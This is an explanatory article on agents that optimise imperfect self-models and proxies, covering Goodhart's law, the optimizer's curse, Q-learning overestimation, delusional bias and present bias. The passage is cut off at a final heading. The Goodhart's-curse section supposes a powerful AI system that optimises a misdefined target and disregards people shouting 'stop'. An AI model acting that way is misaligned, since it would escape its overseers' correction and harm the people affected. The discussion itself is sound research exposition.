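# Agents That Optimise Imperfect Models of Themselves, and How Proxy Objectives Fail

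## What are self-models and proxy objectives?

A self-model is an agent's representation of how it behaves or will behave, which it uses to weigh its options. A student who plans to start an essay on Sunday, for example, is relying on a self-model. A proxy objective is a measurable stand-in that an agent pursues in place of its true objective, which is what the agent or its designer wants. Exam marks are a proxy objective when a school uses them to judge its teachers. Self-models and proxy objectives both contain errors, and an agent that picks whichever option scores best by them tends to pick options whose scores are too high. Economists, decision theorists and AI researchers have studied this problem under several names, of which Goodhart's law is the best known.

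### Agents, policies and action values

An agent is anything that takes actions and receives observations. In reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward, the agent also receives a number called the reward after each action and tries to collect as much reward as it can. The history, h, is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for every history, including histories that never occur.

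Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay: with γ = 0.8, a reward of 10 counts as 8 if it comes one step late and as 6.4 if it comes two steps late. The action value, Q, is the total discounted reward to expect from taking action a now and following policy π afterwards:

Q(h, a; π) = the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

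Here r₁ is the reward that directly follows a. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) uses the same definition, rescaled so that every value lies between 0 and 1.

To value an action, an agent must assume some later policy, which is the π in the formula. The action settles only the first step, and its value depends on what the agent does next. A chess sacrifice, for example, is worth something only if the player will follow it up.

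Theories differ on which policy to assume. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, considers every computable environment it might be in and assumes it will choose optimally at every later step. Catt and colleagues define a variant, Self-AIXI, that drops the assumption about later choices. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies that might be producing its own actions, shifts weight towards those that predicted the actions well, and takes the action with the highest Q under that mixture. It therefore optimises only its current action and uses the mixture to predict later ones. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning works this way too, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an everyday example,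 in which you might plan your driving route before visiting a new city but trust your later self to choose your steps.

The agent chooses actions using Q(h, a; m), where m is its modelled policy, but on average it receives Q(h, a; π), where π is its real policy.

### Putting off a job

Suppose doing a job now is worth 6. Deferring it is worth 10 if the agent's later self does the job and 0 if not. In the agent's self-model, the chance that the later self will do it is 90%, but the true chance is 40%. Deferring looks worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than 6, so the agent defers. On average it gets 0.4 × 10 = 4.

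The agent expected 9 and got 4, a shortfall of 5, but it lost only 2 by choosing as it did, because the option it gave up was worth 6. Its model of the outside world, including the job and the payoffs, was perfect, so the error was entirely in its model of itself.

Deferring is the better choice whenever the true chance exceeds 60%, so the agent chooses correctly if its forecast falls on the same side of 60% as the true chance. Had the true chance been 70%, the same overconfident agent would still have done worse than it forecast (7 instead of 9), but it would have been right to defer. A pessimistic agent that forecasts 50% when the true chance is 80% does the job now for 6 and passes up 8. Since it never defers, it also never gathers the evidence that would correct its forecast.

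KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each outcome, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, then average these logarithms using the first distribution as weights:

KL(p‖m) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / m(x)]

With the true chances (40% done, 60% not done) as p and the self-model's (90% and 10%) as m, the KL divergence is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) = −0.324 + 1.075, or about 0.75. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is not symmetric, and swapping p and m gives about 0.55. It becomes infinite if the model rules out something that can happen, as when an agent is certain it will do the job but sometimes does not. Researchers also use the KL divergence between a policy after optimisation and the same policy before it as one measure of optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly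 a process selects for high scores.

Catt and colleagues compare policies with a different measure, total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. In the deferral example it is 0.5. They use a known result that, when values range from 0 to 1, the values of two policies differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of histories they produce. The deferral example reaches this limit. If the payoff of 10 is rescaled to 1, the agent expects 0.9 and gets 0.4, a difference of 0.5. A self-model with a small error by this measure therefore gives a nearly correct estimate of value, though close to the 60% line even a small error is enough to change the agent's choice.

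### Why a self-model leaves things out

An agent cannot close the gap between m and π by storing an exact copy of itself and reading off what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant, whose paper surveys the theoretical problems of agents that are part of the world they act on, explain that a fully detailed model of the world would have to include the agent in full detail, so the self-model would be as big as the whole agent. A counting argument leads to the same conclusion. A memory of n bits can be in 2ⁿ different states, and any smaller part of that memory has fewer. If the agent uses only part of its memory to describe itself, at least two of its possible states must share a description.

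A description need not be a copy. Programmers, for example, have long written programs that print their own source code. A fractal, which contains exact miniatures of itself, is a weaker example because it needs infinitely many points and a real computer's memory is finite. The counting argument shows only that no scheme can give every possible state its own shorter description, so an agent that happens to be regular could still have a short one. Demski and Garrabrant also grant that an agent smaller than its world might still hold the right model of it.

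Such an agent would have a description of itself without knowing what the description implies. Working out what a program will do takes computation, and if an agent runs its own code to find out, that run contains another run of the same code, and so on without end. Demski and Garrabrant describe this loop for two agents that simulate each other, but it also arises when one agent simulates itself. They call uncertainty about what one's own beliefs imply "logical uncertainty", and compressing the description does not remove it.

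Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering limited computing power. An agent deciding whether to acquire more computing power cannot use its current resources to work out what it would conclude with more, and its environment keeps changing while it tries. Hibbard proposes that the agent learn a model of itself from its past, just as it learns a model of its environment. He does not consider this circular, because an agent with a limited history and limited resources learns only an approximate model of either. On this view, a self-model is an estimate from data and is subject to error.

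### Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the usual formal picture of a proxy. A regulator has a true goal, which assigns a number to every state of some system. Because its knowledge is incomplete, the regulator acts on a metric instead and permits only states that score at or above a threshold. A higher threshold means more optimisation pressure. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation makes the statistical relationship between the metric and the goal collapse.

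Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Goodhart's law* (2018), his first-person account reposted by a central-banking blog, describes how it came about. In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far kept the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property bust would have disturbed some of them anyway, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". By his own account, it was "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation rather than any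 deeper analysis.

The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities, *'Improving ratings'*. It drew on a similar formulation that Keith Hoskin had published the year before. Goodhart described a tendency of statistical regularities, while the popular version covers every measure and allows no exceptions. Taken literally, the popular version is too strong. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, selecting on an imperfect metric still raises the true goal on average, though by less than the metric indicates.

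Goodhart's law is related to Campbell's law and the Lucas critique. Campbell's law holds that the more a social indicator matters for decisions, the more people corrupt it. Manheim and Garrabrant note that it arguably came before Goodhart's law. The Lucas critique, from economics, holds that people change their behaviour when policy changes. Goodhart considers his own law rather more general, because authorities that have set a target often have a reason to show that they met it, and may adjust their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others.

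### Four ways a proxy fails

Scott Garrabrant first separated four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), and his paper with Manheim developed them. That paper is about regulators and their metrics, but an agent that chooses by Q(h, a; m) is also optimising a proxy, because its forecast stands in for Q(h, a; π), the reward it will really get. Applying the four mechanisms to an agent's forecasts about itself is an extrapolation from Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, and the examples of it here are illustrations rather than findings.

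Regressional failure comes from noise. If a metric equals the true value plus a random error, a very high score usually reflects a high true value and a lucky error together, which is why the option that looks best tends to disappoint. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a basketball team picked on height alone: height does go with ability, but the chosen players will on average be less good than their height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact metric escapes this. Now take an agent with fifty jobs it could defer and fifty noisy estimates of its own reliability. The estimates may be right on average, yet the deferrals that look most attractive will include too many of the ones where the agent flattered itself. (The single job worth 6 or 10 was a plainer case. That forecast was wrong before any selection began.)

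In extremal failure, optimisation pushes into a region where the relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so a link between measured wind speed and damage that held in ordinary weather breaks down in a storm. Similarly, an agent might have learned how reliable it is from errands it put off by a day. If it searches through enough plans, it may settle on one that defers everything for a year, even though it has almost no evidence about how reliable it is over delays that long.

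In causal failure, a proxy and a goal are correlated until someone intervenes on the proxy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example that carrying an umbrella does not make it rain. Similarly, an agent may notice that it finishes its jobs on days when it writes a list, when in fact it writes lists only on quiet days. Writing a list on a busy day then raises the agent's forecast that it will finish the job, but doesn't help it finish. The forecast can also change the outcome, since an agent that feels sure of doing the job later sets no reminder and so becomes less likely to do it. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate self-reference with a map of an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road differently to prove it wrong. A belief about one's own choice can also help make itself true, as in their five-and-ten problem, where an agent reasons its way into taking five dollars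 instead of ten.

Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goals. According to Demski and Garrabrant, it is what most people have in mind when they cite Goodhart. The stock example, which may be legend, is that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. Of the four kinds of failure, this is the hardest to apply to self-forecasts, because a single agent with settled goals has no opponent. It applies only when a later self or a component of the agent has different goals. A later self that prefers leisure could keep its small promises in order to be trusted with a large one. A planning component that gains whenever the agent adopts its plans would benefit from forecasting that the agent will follow them diligently. Such a component can arise without anyone intending it, because, Demski and Garrabrant argue, some candidates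 in a large enough search space will carry out adversarial strategies.

The four kinds of failure often occur together, but Demski and Garrabrant expect them to emerge in a rough order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and finally adversarial. An agent that has corrected for noise in its forecasts may therefore look safe under weak optimisation but still fail in the other three ways when it searches harder.

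## Why does the option that looks best tend to disappoint?

Regressional failure, in which a high score reflects luck as well as merit, has a precise form in decision theory. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that when someone estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. The optimizer's curse generalises the winner's curse of auctions, where the winning bidder has usually overestimated what the item was worth.

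### From unbiased estimates to a biased choice

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let μ(i) be the true value of option i and V(i) its estimate. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero whatever the true values are. Call the option with the highest estimate c, for chosen, and the option with the highest true value b, for best. Then

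V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The left inequality holds because no option is truly worth more than b, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than c. The last term averages zero, since b does not depend on the estimates. The disappointment, V(c) − μ(c), therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever another option has some chance of outscoring b.

In Smith and Winkler's examples, which Ben-Haim reprints, every option has a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates averages 0.85 and the highest of ten averages 1.54, so someone who picks the option with the highest of ten estimates expects 1.54 on average and gets 0.

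Usually some options really are better than others. Suppose there are ten, and that their true values and the errors in their scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Each score is the sum of a true value and an error, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of ten standard normal draws averages about 1.54, so the best score averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18. True values and errors contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any score is true value. The option with the best score is therefore worth about 1.09 on average, half of what its score suggests.

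Choosing by score was still a good idea, although it was a mistake to expect a value of 2.18. A random pick would be worth 0 on average, and someone who could see the true values would get 1.54, so choosing by the noisy scores achieves about 70% of the possible gain.

The disappointment is smaller when the options differ more in value. With three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, it falls from 0.85 when Δ is 0 to 0.54 when Δ is 1 and 0.21 when Δ is 2. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's correction to their article (2007). A simulation error had led them to print 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two, so the disappointment shrinks more slowly than they first reported.

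The disappointment is also smaller when the options' estimates share the same errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate is 0.5 too high on average. If the errors always agree, the two estimates are equal, so choosing between them can't favour an overestimate and the average error is zero.

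### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence and combine it with a prior, which is a distribution describing what such options are usually worth. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the corrected value is a weighted average:

corrected value = w × score + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every score towards the prior mean. In the ten-option case, both variances are 1 and the prior mean is 0, so w is ½ and a score of 2.18 becomes 1.09, which is the option's expected true value.

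Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so here the correction improves the forecast without changing the choice. It can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. With the same prior, a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a score of 4 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.8. Without the correction, an agent picks noisy options too often. In *Goodhart's Curse*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines five actions worth $10 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $2, and five that lose $20 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $100. One of the losing actions will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten.

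One reader of Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the corrected values are also estimates, so choosing the highest one should lead to the same disappointment. But the raw scores and corrected values are unbiased in different senses. The raw scores are right on average for given true values, but a decision-maker knows only the scores. The corrected values are right on average for given scores. Since the scores determine which option is chosen, choosing the best one adds no further bias.

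That answer requires a correct prior and a correct model of the errors. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens without them in A/B tests, the randomised experiments companies use to decide which product changes to launch. In its simulations, shrinkage with the right prior removed the bias regardless of the launch threshold. When the true effects were larger than the prior assumed, shrinkage pulled the estimates down too far. When very large effects were much more common than the prior assumed, it could do worse than no correction.

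Mudd and colleagues also used 167 real experiments from Meta that the company later repeated on new samples. Simple shrinkage came 12% closer to the repeat results than the raw estimates did, and a version that shrinks very large estimates less came 21% closer. Shrinking large estimates less makes sense if large effects really occur, but if the errors were heavy-tailed instead, large estimates would deserve more suspicion.

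Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, likewise found that no single correction is best in every case. In their simulations, the raw estimate did best when the treatments differed a lot. Cross-fitting, which picks the winner with one part of the data and scores it with another, did best when the treatments were similar.

### Q-learning and the agent's own next action

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, builds the optimizer's curse into an agent's forecasts about itself. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, a state being the situation it is in. After it takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards

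r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. This term is a forecast of what the agent will do next and what that will be worth. The same noisy estimates both select the next action and score it, so the score is too high on average. The self-model may be right about the action, since an agent that always follows its estimates will indeed take the action with the highest one. It is still wrong about what the action is worth.

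*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Thrun and Schwartz with identifying this bias in 1993 and explains why it compounds. An inflated value for one state enters the updates for the states that lead to it, and from there the updates for earlier states. Suppose every state offers ten equally good actions, γ is 0.9, and every estimate carries fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1. Taking the maximum of the ten estimates then adds 1.54 on average. One step back, the estimates are too high by 0.9 × 1.54, or 1.39. Two steps back, the excess is 0.9 × (1.39 + 1.54), or 2.63. Far enough back, it levels off near 13.9, nine times what a single maximum adds.

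The noise usually shrinks as the agent gathers data. If the agent keeps a separate entry for every state and action, Q-learning converges to the correct values under standard conditions, but this can take a long time. For a simple problem with k actions, *ADDQ* (2025) proves that the average overestimation after n episodes is at least of the order of σ√(k log k)/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Halving that lower bound takes four times as many episodes. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives separate upper bounds for overestimates and underestimates, and the bound for overestimates can shrink more slowly. The actual errors may not follow these bounds, but Lee constructed examples in which they do. If the noise never fades, the bias remains. In one experiment, *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman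 Operator* (2025) added zero-mean noise to the estimates inside the maximum, and Q-learning settled on values above the optimal ones.

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, separates selection from scoring, much as cross-fitting does. The agent keeps two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and trains them on different experiences. To update Q₁, it finds the next action that Q₁ rates highest and then uses the value that Q₂ gives to that action:

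r + γ Q₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a′)

Updates to Q₂ swap the roles of Q₁ and Q₂. If Q₁ overestimates an action by luck, Q₂ is no more likely to overestimate that action than any other. In the ten-option case, a second, independent score for the winning option would average 1.09, the same as its true value. But the truly best option averages 1.54, so double Q-learning tends to underestimate the value of the best available action. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) reviews later methods, some of which aim to reduce this underestimation.

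### Overestimation in deep reinforcement learning

A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. The usual fix for its overestimation, Double DQN, trains only one network, using the current version to select the next action and an older copy to score it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, on 49 Atari games this cut overestimation by a factor of three to five and improved median performance by 20%.

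Double DQN still overestimates because the older copy of the network shares many of the current network's errors, as Nagarajan, White and Machado explain in *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025). They trained two sets of estimates on different samples of experience and used each set to score the actions chosen by the other. Across 57 Atari games, their method overestimated less than Double DQN and outperformed it on 47. The two sets share most of a single neural network, so their errors are probably not fully independent either.

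Work from 2026 treats the problem as unsolved. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that Double DQN does not remove all estimation error, and *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* studies large sets of actions, where the maximum is taken over a larger number of noisy estimates. Some methods deliberately err on the low side, for example by using the smaller of two estimates.

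### Delusional bias

An agent can misjudge its own future actions even when its estimates contain no noise. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) identifies an error called delusional bias. An agent with this bias updates its value estimates as if it could later make a combination of choices that no single policy available to it allows. The error can arise when the agent computes its values from a limited number of parameters instead of storing each value separately, because adjusting a parameter to change one choice then changes other choices too.

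Their example has four states in a row and no discounting. In each state the agent can advance or stop. Advancing from the fourth state gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Stopping gives no reward, except in the first state, where it gives 0.3 and has a 10% chance of sending the agent to the fourth state. An agent that always advanced would receive a total reward of 2.

This agent cannot always advance, because it computes all its values from two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. It values advancing at 0.8θ₁ in the second state and −θ₁ in the third, and stopping at 0 in both, so it will advance from the second state only if θ₁ is positive and from the third only if θ₁ is negative. The best policy it can follow is to stop in the first state and advance if it lands in the fourth, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average.

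Q-learning does not find that policy. When it updates the value of advancing from the second state, it assumes that the agent will then advance from the third, which requires a negative θ₁. But raising the value of advancing from the second state increases θ₁. These updates conflict and, if the agent acts at random half the time to explore, settle at about θ₁ = −0.235 and θ₂ = 0.279. The same parameters set the values in the fourth state, where advancing now scores 0.235 and stopping 0.279. The agent therefore stops there too, giving up the reward of 2, and earns only 0.3. Setting θ₁ to −2 and θ₂ to 0.5 would have produced the best available policy, with correct values for every choice it makes.

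The agent forecasts choices that it could make individually, but it cannot make all of them under one policy. Double Q-learning does not solve this problem because it addresses noise, and more data or computation does not solve it either. A larger network does not remove it, because any network of fixed size cannot express some combinations of choices.

Lu and colleagues' remedy is to store with each value the parameter settings under which the agent would make the choices that the value depends on. When an update combines two values, it keeps only the settings that fit both and discards the combination if there are none. The agent ends up with several values for each action, one for each set of compatible settings, and chooses the best policy at the end. They proved that this finds the best available policy if the agent keeps the values in a table.

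The method takes a lot of computation. For a policy class of fixed complexity, the number of sets grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, but a table of them is still impractical for large problems. The agent must also keep checking whether any parameter setting produces a given combination of choices. This check is quick for linear functions like the one in the example but NP-hard for neural networks, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

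*ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) replaced the strict check with a penalty on values that contradict the choices assumed in earlier updates. With one fixed penalty weight, it beat DQN in 11 of 19 Atari games and Double DQN in 11. With the best of five weights for each game, it beat DQN in 16 and Double DQN in 17, but picking the best of five noisy results is subject to the optimizer's curse.

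A fuller version, which also searched through alternative sets of commitments, raised the scores of pre-trained networks by an average of 189% across 59 games. A few games account for much of that average, including one whose score rose 35-fold. Compared with a baseline that had the same extra training and tracked as many candidate networks, the method scored at least 10% higher in 16 games and more than 1% lower in 8. Delusional bias therefore seems to occur in practice, but removing it brings a modest benefit in most games.

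### Goodhart's curse

The optimizer's curse affects agents that are estimating the right quantity. Goodhart's curse, Yudkowsky's name for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, covers agents that may be estimating the wrong one. Suppose people try to convey their true objective, V, to a powerful AI system, but it ends up optimising a proxy, U. Even if U is an unbiased estimate of V, it will tend to exceed V in the outcomes where U is highest. This can happen without any hostility in the system, because searching for very high values of U is enough to cause it.

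Yudkowsky also describes a kind of error that learning does not remove. He distinguishes T, the formal target, from U, the system's current estimate of it. Evidence brings U closer to T, but if the designers defined T wrongly, evidence does not bring T closer to V. In his example, the designers define human values by reference to human brains. At first the system knows little about brains, so it is unsure of T and treats people's warnings as evidence about it. Later it scans a brain in full detail and works out that T is highest when people are on heroin. It is now certain about T, so it learns nothing from people shouting "stop!"

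A wide enough search also weakens the Bayesian correction, because it favours options for which the prior or the assumed error variance is badly wrong, just as it favours options with lucky scores. Yudkowsky expects Goodhart's curse to get worse as AI systems become more powerful, because a larger search has more chances to find these errors.

It is less clear when this does real harm, and Yudkowsky conceded that nobody had convincingly worked out the exact conditions. He pointed out that when two normal variables are positively correlated, as in the ten-option case, selecting on one still raises the other. With 1,000 options instead of ten, the best score would average 4.58 and its true value 2.29. The disappointment would roughly double, but so would the value obtained. More search does harm only when the proxy and the true objective are related differently, as they can be when errors are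 heavy-tailed.

Yudkowsky also hints at what that other way might be, using smiles as a proxy for happiness. Making people happy would produce more smiles than usual, so pursuing the true objective also raises the proxy. The reverse does not hold, because the way to get the most smiles might be to make vast numbers of molecule-sized smiley faces, with almost no happiness in them.

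## What happens when an agent misjudges what it will do later?

An agent with delusional bias counts on later choices that it will not make. People often do the same, because their preferences change as something unpleasant or pleasant gets closer. Economists have modelled such changes since Robert Strotz's work in 1956, and philosophers ask whether someone who foresees a lapse should plan around it.

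### Present bias

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) illustrates present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now, with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, almost everyone will choose the seven hours, but when 1 April comes, most will want to put the work off.

An ordinary discount factor cannot produce this reversal, because it keeps the relative value of two dates the same whenever one asks. The β-δ model, which Phelps and Pollak proposed in 1968, adds a second factor. A series of benefits and costs u₀, u₁, u₂, … that begins today is worth

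u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, like γ in reinforcement learning. The factor β shrinks everything after today by the same proportion, and a person with β = 1 has no present bias. With β = 0.8 and δ = 1, the two jobs count as 5.6 and 6.4 hours in February, so the shorter one looks better. On 1 April the seven hours count in full while the eight still count as 6.4, so waiting looks better.

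In the model, a person is a series of selves who each choose by their own preferences, so a planner must predict what the later selves will do. A sophisticated planner knows that these selves will be present-biased too. A naive planner expects them to carry out today's plan, as if their β were 1. A partly naive planner expects some bias but underestimates it, believing that the later β will be between its true value and 1 (Laibson, 2018, lecture).

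### A task with a deadline

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's main example, someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the loss from missing one is 3, then 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday the person chooses, so only the losses matter. With β = ½ and δ = 1, the person counts a loss today in full and a later loss at half its value.

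A planner without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday, at a cost of 3. The other two planners compare today's cost with half the cost on the day when they expect to write the report if they wait:

| Saturday | Cost today | Waiting, to the naive planner | Waiting, to the sophisticated planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (expects to write on day 2) | 2.5 (expects day 2) |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (expects day 3) | 6.5 (expects day 4) |
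| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (expects day 4) | 6.5 (expects day 4) |
| 4 | 13 | must write | must write |

The naive planner prefers to wait on each of the first three Saturdays, so it writes the report on the last one and loses 13. The sophisticated planner works backwards. It knows that it would wait on the third Saturday, because the discounted loss from waiting is 6.5 and the loss from writing the report that day is 8. Waiting on the second Saturday would therefore mean writing the report on the last, so it will write the report on the second and lose 5 instead. On the first Saturday it foresees this and can safely wait.

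Both planners have the same preferences and know the same film schedule. They part on the second Saturday, and only because the naive planner wrongly expects to write the report on the third. The naive planner pays 10 more than someone without present bias. The bias itself accounts for 2 of that, since the sophisticated planner also pays 5 instead of 3, and the false self-forecast accounts for the other 8. (With no deadline the naive planner might never write the report, much as in the procrastination paradox, a puzzle about agents that trust their later selves.)

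A better forecast does not always help. With the same costs, a partly naive planner who expects a later β of 0.6 foresees that the third self will wait, because 8 is more than 0.6 × 13 = 7.8. This planner therefore writes the report on the second Saturday. A planner who expects a later β of 0.7 thinks the third self will write it, because 8 is less than 0.7 × 13 = 9.1. That planner knows more about the bias than a fully naive one but still incurs the cost of 13.

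Accurate self-knowledge can even do harm. Suppose the person has a free ticket for one of the four films, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, and enjoys the film at once. Someone without present bias waits for the last film. The naive planner also intends to wait but gives in on the third Saturday, because 8 now beats half of 13. The sophisticated planner foresees that lapse. On the second Saturday, waiting would lead to the film worth 8, which counts as 4, so the planner would take the film worth 5. On the first Saturday, waiting would therefore lead to the film worth 5, which counts as 2.5, so the planner takes the film worth 3. The naive planner's mistaken belief that they will wait for the last film partly offsets the bias, because it leads them to pass up the first two films.

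O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in this kind of one-off task the sophisticated planner never acts later than the naive one. Acting sooner helps when costs are immediate and often hurts when rewards are immediate. They judge outcomes by the person's long-run preferences, which weigh all dates equally. If there is an upper limit on the size of any single cost or reward, a slight present bias can cause severe losses only for naive planners when costs are immediate, and only for sophisticated planners when rewards are immediate.

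The sophisticated planner could avoid the trap with a commitment device, which restricts or penalises later choices. On the first Saturday, the film worth 13 counts as 6.5, so the planner would give up today's film to lock in the last one. Real commitment devices include alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs, which are savings schemes for the holiday. Laibson gives an example in which effort e lowers utility by ½e² at once and raises it by e later. Someone planning ahead wants e = 1. When the time comes, the later benefit counts only as βe, so the person chooses e = β, which is half the planned effort if β is ½. A sophisticated planner would pay for a device that prevents this shortfall, but a naive planner sees no use for the device because they don't expect to fall short.

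### Paying for the gym

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier studied the contracts and daily attendance of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over about three years. Members could pay monthly with automatic renewal, pay yearly, or buy passes. At two of the clubs, a ten-visit pass cost $100, or $10 a visit.

The main result comes from 866 members who started on a monthly contract without a large employer subsidy. In their first six months they paid about $75 a month and went 4.4 times a month, or $17.27 a visit. Four in five would have spent less by buying passes for the same number of visits. The earliest to join lost an average of $614 over their whole membership.

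DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 48 people in a California shopping mall. The gym users among them expected to go 9.5 times in the following month, while members in the club records went 4.17 times a month on average. At 9.5 visits, a $75 contract costs about $8 a visit, so choosing it makes sense for someone who expects to go that often. The comparison is indirect, since the forecasts and the attendance figures come from different people.

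Members were also slow to leave. On average, 2.3 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract, which cost the member $187. Members who started on monthly contracts were 17% more likely than those on annual contracts to still be enrolled after a year, although they had paid extra for the freedom to cancel.

DellaVigna and Malmendier weigh nine explanations. Risk aversion is an unlikely one because the sums are small. A dislike of paperwork would explain the choice only if members would pay more than $70 to avoid spending a few minutes filling in a form for a pass. Pressure from sales staff may have contributed, but it does not explain the forecasts in the survey. Lack of information is not enough either, because members whose health insurer had told them of a $6 price per visit still chose monthly contracts that cost them $10.31 a visit.

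A more serious rival explanation is that members wanted a commitment device, but this doesn't explain why they were slow to cancel. A flat fee makes each extra visit free, so a sophisticated planner might overpay in order to go more often. In DellaVigna and Malmendier's calculations, though, a sophisticated planner with a β of 0.8 who has stopped going cancels within about five days on average. A naive planner with a β of 0.7 can take two months, as the real members did, although this match depends on how much the effort of cancelling varies from day to day. DellaVigna and Malmendier conclude that members probably overestimated either their future self-control or their future efficiency at getting things done. The data do not separate these two explanations, but under either one, members had an inaccurate model of themselves.

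### Learning the wrong lesson

With experience, people can learn to forecast their own behaviour accurately while still misunderstanding its cause. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, model someone who remembers past actions but not exactly why they took them, and who stubbornly underrates an unwelcome motive such as present bias. When such people behave worse than they expected, they revise their other beliefs instead of their belief about that motive. A student who goes to too many parties comes to exaggerate how much fun parties are, and a smoker decides that smoking helps concentration.

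Suppose a student's weekly hours of partying equal the expected fun from parties minus the weight the student gives to their later cost. The true average fun is 10, and the later cost is 4. The student's β is ½, but the student believes it is 1. Half of the student's estimate of the fun comes from that week's invitations, and half from a general belief about parties.

At first the general belief is correct, so the student expects to party for 10 − 4 = 6 hours but actually parties for 10 − 2 = 8. To explain the extra hours, the student concludes that parties are more fun than they seemed. That belief leads to more partying and further revisions, until the general belief settles at 14. The estimate of the fun then averages 12, halfway between 10 and 14, and the student parties for 12 − 2 = 10 hours. The student's forecast is now correct, because someone with no present bias who thought the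 fun was 14 would also party for 14 − 4 = 10 hours. However, the student still parties for two hours more than someone who admitted to the same bias would.

Heidhues and colleagues call this apparent sophistication. The student's self-model gives correct predictions in familiar situations but wrong ones when circumstances change. If the later cost rises from 4 to 6, for example, the student expects to cut back by two hours but cuts back by only one.

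Economists usually count people as sophisticated if they predict their own behaviour correctly, so this student would qualify. Nobody has tested for apparent sophistication directly. Heidhues and colleagues point to a 2022 study of payday loans by Allcott and others, in which borrowers mispredicted how they would respond to a change in incentives. In Heidhues and colleagues' model, self-deception is not always harmful. If the person is unsure when to act rather than how much to do, the false belief can sometimes cancel out the bias.

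### Professor Procrastinate

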